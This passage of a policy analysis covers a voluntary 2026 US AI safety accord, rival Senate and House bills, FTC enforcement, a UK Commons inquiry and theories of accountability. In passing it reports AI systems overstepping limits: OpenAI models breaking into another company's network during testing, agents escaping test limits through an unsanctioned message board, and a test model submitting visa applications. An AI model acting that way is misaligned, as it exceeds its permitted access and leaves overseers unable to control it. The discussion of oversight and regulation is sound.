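The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, and no agency enforces it. Business Standard points out that it also doesn't require a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and will presumably pay for it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the auditors may end up assessing them against rules the companies wrote themselves. A board committee is a forum in Bovens's terms, because it can question managers and put their jobs at risk, but it is part of the company and owes its duties to the shareholders.

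When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding in any way, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." He also compared it to a constitution, which is odd because courts enforce the American one. Trump's signature is also hard to interpret, because all four layers are tasks for the companies, not the government.

### The promises of July 2023

President Biden had obtained a similar set of promises three years earlier. Seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined them in September. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to research bias and privacy, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

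The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments, omitting bias, privacy and content marking, but it is more specific about how a company should organize its safety work. The 2023 commitments did not require a standing auditor or a board committee.

The accord is weaker on disclosure than the promises companies made in 2023. Those companies promised to tell the public what their new models could do and where they fell short, and journalists later used that promise against Google. Under the accord, the auditors and internal teams report to the board. Because journalists and members of Congress won't see the results, they will find it harder to catch a company breaking its promises.

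The companies that made commitments under Biden meant to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and Biden followed the commitments with an executive order three months later. On future regulation, the accord contains only the remark that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The Speaker at the White House

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, attended the meeting and spoke to reporters in the White House driveway. According to Roll Call, he praised a "statement of principles" made on behalf of the industry and described its internal controls and layers of review. He said that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue assessing the matter, but he did not commit to any legislation. Trump came out moments later. When asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves,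 he said they were "outstanding people".

When Johnson recommended the pledge, neither chamber had debated it and most members of the House could not have read it, because the White House did not publish the text until later that day.

The Speaker endorsed the companies' promises before any committee had examined them. His endorsement did not bind the House, and congressional leaders often appear beside a president of their own party. But the Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on, including any that would turn the accord into law. The House can also question the companies about their promises. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic representative from New York, complained of "another closed-door meeting" and said that the public deserved transparent answers from the executives.

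### One objection in the Senate

Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some of this compulsory. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

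Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without the normal steps if no senator objects. A contested bill normally goes to a committee, then waits for the majority leader to bring it to the floor, and often needs 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had just passed the Senate. But the normal steps protect each senator's right to debate and amend a bill, so any senator can insist on them without persuading anyone or giving a reason. The Senate does not vote on the request, so its failure does not show how many senators support the bill.

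Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He said that a federal standard also had to deal with the growing number of different state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said that Congress must involve both parties and not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

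Cruz was right that the process was hasty. Warner's bill had no number yet, and the Senate would have created a new regulator without any amendments. However, Cruz chairs the committee that would be expected to hold hearings on such a bill, so he was well placed to give it the examination he wanted. His point about judges is also incomplete. A judge can decide whether a regulator has abused its power, but somebody with technical staff has to examine the model first.

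Some states already require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California has created a process for validating AI auditors. If Congress overrode these laws without imposing comparable duties, voluntary promises would replace companies' current legal obligations.

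Warner's request at least made senators argue about AI safety in public, which nobody had to do before signing the accord.

### Can the companies police themselves?

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether the Senate trusted companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves when they could maximize their share price instead. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) He said he was not questioning any individual chief executive. Even a conscientious chief executive may hesitate to delay a model for more testing if a rival will release its own first. A legal duty would apply to both companies, as well as to Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord.

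Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. On the day of the accord, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". In December she cited Nvidia as proof, after senators questioned Huang about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy and the risk that advanced chips had reached China. That episode concerns export controls and is little evidence of whether safety audits work, though Huang is one of the accord's six signatories.

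Supporters of self-regulation can reply that the companies understand their models far better than any legislator, and that they can hire an auditor in weeks. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and wrote that the layers of review should give people more confidence in the technology. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested that the industry could first work out which rules it can operate under. Those rules might then lead to a form of certification, like the international standards for quality management, and state legislatures could learn from the result. This is a reasonable way to develop technical standards, but certification is useful to outsiders only if a company can fail the assessment.

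Trump's main argument is competition with China, and some Republicans in the House share his caution. Roger Williams of Texas told Reuters, in *I'm not a doomer*, that Congress should begin by letting the private sector compete and grow. In the same article, Warner dismissed talk of human extinction but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He thought American companies would benefit from international cooperation on safety.

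Competitors who voluntarily agree on standards also risk being accused of restricting competition. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting safety work from antitrust law, which a presidential accord cannot do.

The summer's incidents are a stronger argument for compulsory reporting than for some of the other proposals. To their credit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed their incidents themselves. But Alaska Native News cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them. Congress has no regular way to learn which of these were serious. Warner's reporting deadlines would have given a government body that information without letting it block any release.

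### The rival bills

Warner's was one of several AI safety bills before Congress or in preparation, and none had become law by early December 2026.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also sought unanimous consent on 16 September, for his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require any company selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but the company would decide whether to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. A narrower definition of "advanced" could have met Paul's objection, but unanimous consent leaves little room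 to negotiate one.

Cruz was working on a different bill about catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely route to a law that year but reported disputes over how far it should go. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the morning of the accord and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections. Warner, who was reviewing the proposal, told Reuters that it was well-intentioned but too focused on disclosing incidents after they happened.

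Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their own bill. On the day of the accord, Hawley wrote in *The Washington Post* that the government should require national security testing before a model is released. His position is closer to Warner's than to Trump's.

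The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. It shares much with the accord, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation, but would make these legal duties. Members of the House could therefore have voted on a compulsory version of much of what Johnson praised in the White House driveway. The bill was still pending in the autumn.

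Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk-management framework, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, told WFTV in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

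Democrats also disagree about who should do the work. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz said it made no sense to take the subject away from his committee and others. Some incoming Democratic chairs in the House evidently agree, since Lau and colleagues describe reports that they lobbied against a select panel to protect their own areas. A single committee could build expertise and follow the accord from one deadline to the next, but existing committees already oversee the departments involved and can start in January.

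### Auditors by the end of December

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it four leaders. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains how they divided the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also run a working group on the accord. Cairncross's office reportedly made the request about British testers. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

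At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

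The leaders had already dealt with their first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. They warned all AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but did not say what the penalty would be. The companies had some reason to take the warning seriously, since the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two models in June. But the threat of further export controls is a poor substitute for a published penalty, because neither the company nor Congress can know in advance what would trigger them.

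On 3 December, officials and the six companies added dates to the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then, the companies will also announce a process for controls to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. They will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

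These are the accord's first dates, and outsiders can check whether companies meet some of them, such as the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor. However, Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies have no date for finishing an audit and face no penalty for missing a deadline, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover. The companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry group, which may save officials time but puts an intermediary between the government and each developer.

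Michael's office should receive the warnings about incidents. The audits go to the board committees, and the accord does not require companies to share them with the government. The White House's account of the December meeting mentions no report to Congress. Members can ask Clayton what he knows, and the intelligence committees oversee his office, but they do much of their work in private.

From January, a Democratic committee chair can subpoena the companies themselves. The first audits may not exist by then, so the chair might begin with the auditors' contracts. These should show what each auditor may examine, who can see the findings and whether the company can end the contract early. The minutes of the January board meetings would also be useful.

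### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the accord?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may already be punishable under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's policy since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The commission has long applied this standard to companies that broke their own privacy policies. It accused Facebook of doing so in 2011, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order that settled the case.

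Parts of the accord would support such a case. The companies wrote that each of them was "committed to doing this", whether or not the law required it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes them on building trust "with customers and the public", which makes it harder to argue that they were addressing only the president. Zuckerberg's post would help the commission too, since he told people that the promises should give them more confidence in the products.

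The commission would have a fairly easy case against a company that announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had looked at them. A company that admitted it had missed the December deadline would be harder to pursue, because it could argue that its plans had changed and that it had misled nobody. A case about weak controls would be harder still, because almost any company can maintain that its controls are "robust" and the accord sets no standard by which to prove it wrong. The commission would also have to show that consumers care about such promises when they choose a chatbot, though its policy is to presume that they care about explicit claims and claims about safety.

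Even a successful case might cost the company little at first, because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company later violates it.

Ferguson's two jobs are a bigger obstacle. As chairman of the commission, he would help decide whether to bring a case, but as a leader of the task force, he is partly responsible for the accord's success. He would be accusing a company of misleading the public with a document the president signed. He might still support a case over a flagrant breach, but a company has little reason to fear one over a late or superficial audit.

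Other enforcers do not have this conflict. State attorneys general can bring cases under their states' consumer laws, and Democrats won several of these offices in November. Investors who bought a company's shares can also sue if it misled them about its safety audits. This partly answers Schatz's worry about the coming share sales, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to be careful about what it claims. But it can also protect itself by claiming less, leaving Congress even less to examine.

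## The Commons inquiry into AI companies and its November 2026 report

Two weeks after Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House accord, all four companies sent representatives to answer questions from MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Britain still had no law on frontier AI, so the committee had no legal standard to hold them to. It could use only the ordinary tools of a select committee: questions, publicity and a report.

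Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to the companies on 22 September inviting them to appear, though LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* described the letter as a summons. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), the letter contained ten questions, including whether safety tests should be compulsory, how much access AISI should have to models and training data, and whether executives who authorise a release should be personally responsible for it. The companies had a week to say whether they would come, and the committee also wanted written answers in advance.

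Each company sent a policy specialist. Anthropic's was Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The committee could not have summoned him if he had refused to attend, because he is a member of the House of Lords.

### The hearing of 13 October

The session began with four former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They questioned the industry's safety culture. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, they also described how commercial pressure, contract restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

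Parliament gets most of its information about a company's safety work from the company or from AISI, which sees only what the company agrees to show it. Former staff can describe what happens inside, but they are not a representative sample, since employees who were happy with the safety work had less reason to resign. However, the committee put the former staff's evidence straight to the company representatives on the next panel, who could dispute it in front of the same MPs.

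The MPs asked the companies whether safety rules should be compulsory. Booth-Smith said they should, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon, a vice-president of OpenAI, wanted some duties to be compulsory, starting with incident reporting, and supported an international convention. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta said Britain already had regulators for particular sectors, so it was not starting from scratch.

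Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* reported that OpenAI had already called in September for stricter British rules for the few companies, including itself, that build the most powerful systems. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that Sherman had told another committee in February that the British strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach". The hearing put the disagreement on the parliamentary record, so ministers will find it harder to argue that AI companies as a group oppose a law. Byrne told Wired that he had wanted to expose these differences and to show that nobody could rely on voluntary self-regulation.

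Duff Gordon also told the MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and offered this as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he said the model did not refuse enough requests and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.

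Holding back a finished model is some evidence of that, because the company gives up revenue by doing so. But OpenAI had set the standard, judged the model against it and decided what to do. His account did not show how many refusals would have been enough, or whether a rival would have stopped at the same point. The committee later found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

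The two companies that favoured compulsory rules also said how they would respond if AISI or one of the intelligence agencies warned them that a model was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and could stop the model's training or release. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the agency had convincing evidence. Both said their companies cannot always switch off a model that another company hosts.

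MPs can now quote these statements back to the companies, but under the promise Anthropic decides what counts as convincing. In June a peer had complained that the company released Fable 5 even though AISI had found ways around its safeguards.

The last panel consisted of officials. The committee had been trying to meet Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, since July. He said that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one that AISI considered dangerous. AISI does not certify or approve models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for the time being. The government had said the same when it founded AISI in 2023. But because officials give evidence on behalf of ministers, the committee could cite their answers as the government's own description of the system in 2026.

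The same day, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, gave his annual speech on threats. Infobae reports that he was most concerned about AI's potential to help people make biological weapons, although he said this had not yet happened. Booth-Smith told the MPs that such harm was possible, but that the most immediate risk was in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Mythos had been finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month.

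### Ten weaknesses

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report of a long-term inquiry. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour, the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. It lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, concerning what the government can find out about a model, what it can do to stop a dangerous one, and what happens to people who suffer harm or report a danger.

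Four of the weaknesses concern information about AI systems. AISI has no legal right to examine models, and nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release, or report incidents and near misses afterwards. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to be required to substantiate their claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and reassess a system whenever its capabilities, safeguards or uses change materially.

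This goes further than another Commons committee's 2024 request for the names of companies that refused AISI access. A legal duty would let somebody demand access to the model, whereas publishing a company's name only puts pressure on it. Incident reporting would also help when tests had missed a problem, provided companies could not choose which incidents to report.

Another four are about the power to intervene. The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, and no public body can restrict or halt a model's release. Controls on what companies do with a model before release are also too weak. OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during testing in July, so a law covering only released products would have applied too late.

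The last of the four is about releases that nobody can reverse. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model's parameters, anyone can copy and run the model. Withdrawing the original does not remove the copies, so any check has to take place before publication.

The committee wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. These powers would have less effect on a model that a company trains in California and does not sell in Britain, or on an open-weight model that a Chinese developer puts online. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models, so it also wants an international convention. It asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

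The remaining two weaknesses are about redress. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to obtain a remedy, partly because it is unclear who in the supply chain is responsible. If an AI system gives dangerous advice, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it or the one that used the product. The committee wants a clear liability regime and criminal offences for harmful misuse.

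It also wants better protection for whistleblowers. This would help MPs and regulators as well as staff, since employees may be the only people who know how a company is using an unreleased model. A British law could most easily protect people who work in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's staff in London, and would probably help an engineer in San Francisco much less.

The committee argues that its proposals would help the economy, because businesses and consumers will be slow to adopt technology they do not trust. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the top of a range and covers the possible gain from AI as a whole, so it does not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

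### Who would decide how much risk is acceptable?

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to set up this arrangement.

At present, each company largely makes the first of these decisions itself. If ministers instead set a limit on help with biological weapons, for example, an MP could ask the responsible minister why it was not stricter.

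Ministers could set loose limits, or delay setting any, because they also want investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington. The committee partly anticipates this. According to SCL, the committee says the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. A bill would need to turn that into a duty to publish the limits and the reasons for them, or MPs might learn about a limit only after a company had exceeded it.

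### The human rights committee's single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose 12 members come from both Houses, had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The report made 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to respond, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

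The report's main objection was that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, which puts the responsibility on users instead of designers. It also found that regulators cannot test a system before release or block it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was less worried, however. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Several regulators said their biggest obstacle was a lack of resources rather than legal powers.

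More money would probably help a regulator with the cases it can already take on, such as misuse of personal data. It would not give anyone the right to inspect a frontier model before release, so the committee had good reason to ask for new powers too.

The committee wanted a law creating a single independent AI regulator. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* explains that this body would monitor risks, issue codes of practice, require transparency and impose penalties. It would cover the whole supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems. The committee also wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques and systems that infer people's emotions, after a public consultation on the details. The proposed bans would also cover developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence.

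Byrne's committee and the Joint Committee on Human Rights both want a new regulator, but their reports differ on who should make policy. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the regulator should "set policy, monitor performance" and have the power to enforce its rules. Byrne's committee would let ministers decide how much risk is acceptable.

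An independent regulator could resist pressure from a company or a foreign government more easily than a minister who is negotiating a trade deal, but it would be making political choices, and MPs cannot vote its leaders out of office. Byrne's version makes it clearer whom Parliament should question. It suits decisions about catastrophic risk, where the public has to live with the consequences of a bad choice. The case for leaving detail to the regulator is stronger for matters such as what employers must tell job applicants. A single bill could include both, with ministers setting the main limits and the regulator writing the codes.

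### The Lords committee's view in 2024

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee thought the government was worrying too much about catastrophe. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the peers considered fears about threats to human existence exaggerated. They wanted the government to put near-term dangers first, including cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, and to do more to promote the industry.

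techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* reports that the peers still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and wanted mandatory tests for high-risk models. The peers also warned of regulatory capture, in which a few large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for a law in 2026. A large developer can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor, though OpenAI has said that start-ups with less powerful systems should be exempt.

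Since then, there have been security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence. Peers had already asked for a general AI bill in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

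Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and none of these events proves that the peers were wrong about extinction. They were right to put cyberattacks near the top of their list. But they treated loss of control as a separate and more remote problem, and the summer's incidents involved both at once. Leaving loss of control until later is now much harder to justify.

### The prime minister before the Liaison Committee

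Andy Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. Byrne asked him about AI systems that are getting better faster than people can make them safe, and about companies using AI to improve AI. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham answered by reading from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. In it, AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. AISI thought that, if nothing changed, AI might improve too quickly for people to control, though it stressed how unsure it was.

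He also told MPs that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had used AI tools. He said that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He announced the Cabinet committee on AI, and admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

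Burnham then set out four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Byrne said the principles echoed much of his committee's report, and they did on reporting and independent checks. He then pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would really accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies himself, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. His reply did not settle whether an evaluator could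 publish its evidence over a company's objection.

The government has therefore accepted several of the committee's aims, but not its main proposal. By early December it had not promised an AI safety bill, a new regulator or a legal power for AISI to examine models. Burnham presented his principles as the basis for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants G20 leaders to sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street says he has meanwhile asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

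Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary system no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail*. In September Downing Street rejected a ban on superintelligence but said it was looking at targeted measures against the most serious national security risks. Sobel has introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

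Burnham has good reason to seek an agreement, since Britain cannot control what companies do in the United States or China. But Byrne's committee had warned that international talks must not delay protections at home, and the summit is a year away. The United States belongs to the G20, and according to WSOC-TV, President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

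Incident reporting is the obvious place to start, because Byrne's committee and OpenAI want it to be compulsory and Burnham has accepted the principle. Parliament does not need a treaty to require it of companies operating in Britain. The committee is already examining whether the new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help. The government's reply to the committee's report is due by about 18 January 2027.

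## Who answers when a decision has many authors

Byrne's committee wants ministers to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, partly so that MPs know whom to question. Under the voluntary system, MPs often do not know. AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and by early December 2026 neither Anthropic nor either government had publicly explained why. People in at least four organisations had played some part.

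### Blaming the leader or the whole group

When many officials contribute to a decision, people usually blame either the person in charge or the group as a whole. Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that both habits distort what responsibility means.

Blaming the person in charge is simple, and the sociologist Max Weber favoured it, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of old student notes on the article. But leaders cannot fully control their subordinates and may not know what those subordinates are doing. Leaders also have a reason to accept the blame quickly. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) calls it a familiar ritual when a leader "takes responsibility". The leader typically suffers few consequences, and the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops there.

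Blaming the whole organisation avoids singling out the wrong person, and an organisation can better afford compensation. But it also means that all members are equally guilty or all are excused, whatever each did. Thompson's example is the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Its report blamed a "failure of imagination", among other things, and stated that "information was not shared". Anyone who wanted to reform the agencies could not tell from these statements who had failed to share information, or whose job needed to change.

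Thompson would instead judge each person's own contribution. Officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that if one official can be excused because somebody else would have done the same, all the others can be too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance does not excuse people who chose not to know or were negligent. Thompson compares officials who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship, but still chooses between the two.

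He also advises investigators to describe the outcome precisely. They may never establish who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but they can often find out who skipped a safety precaution.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think it is too quick to conclude that joint action leaves gaps in individual responsibility "in principle". Their objection has merit, because several people can each be responsible for a different part of one outcome. Thompson disagrees with them less than it appears, since he also thinks that investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. He still maintains that the harm from a large failure can exceed all that individuals can fairly answer for.

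For that remainder, Thompson proposes naming people in advance to oversee how an organisation works and correct its faults, so that if it later fails, everyone will know whom to ask. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but he admits that the two requirements conflict, because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. AISI has the same difficulty with the companies whose models it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

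### Many hands in computing

Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computers in 1996 and found many hands at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, and separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a system. The system also depends on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware instead. She described three other ways responsibility can disappear. Developers treat errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates her analysis.

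Companies now often build products on a model that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues point out that the model, already the work of many people, then passes to many more. They still think engineers can trace the resulting harms, although doing so is difficult.

Blaming the computer is especially tempting with AI agents. Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in her September letter to Narayan that OpenAI's agents had "escaped the test limits" by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. That may be accurate, but MPs cannot question an agent. Onwurah could also have asked who at OpenAI had set the limits for the agents and who was supposed to be watching them.

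### Doesn't a minister already answer?

A defender of British practice could say that ministerial responsibility solved this problem long ago. The minister answers for the department no matter who did the work, so MPs do not have to trace every contribution. This fits Bovens's definition, under which the person who has to explain need not be the one at fault. It is also a good reason to keep questioning ministers first, because an inquiry that went straight to junior officials would punish people who cannot defend themselves in Parliament, and might let the minister avoid blame.

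The convention works well when one department controls the matter. Onwurah's letter had also asked about Matt Clifford, who was joining Anthropic while chairing the research funder ARIA. The science minister replied in detail (McDonald, 2026). Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford had decided to step down on 6 September, two days after the date of her letter. The minister could give these dates because his department sponsors ARIA and had set the conditions. He left the questions on AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

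It works less well when a department controls only part of the matter. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, and had no strict duty to, because Byrne had asked about regulation in general.

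MPs have also questioned the Foreign Office. In a written question, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore replied for the department on 3 December that Britain regularly discusses AI with the United States, but did not say whether they had discussed the pause. He also said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", without mentioning the exception in September.

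Outsiders were confused too. On 9 September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) still described AISI as part of DSIT, which Burnham had abolished seven weeks earlier.

### Who controlled what

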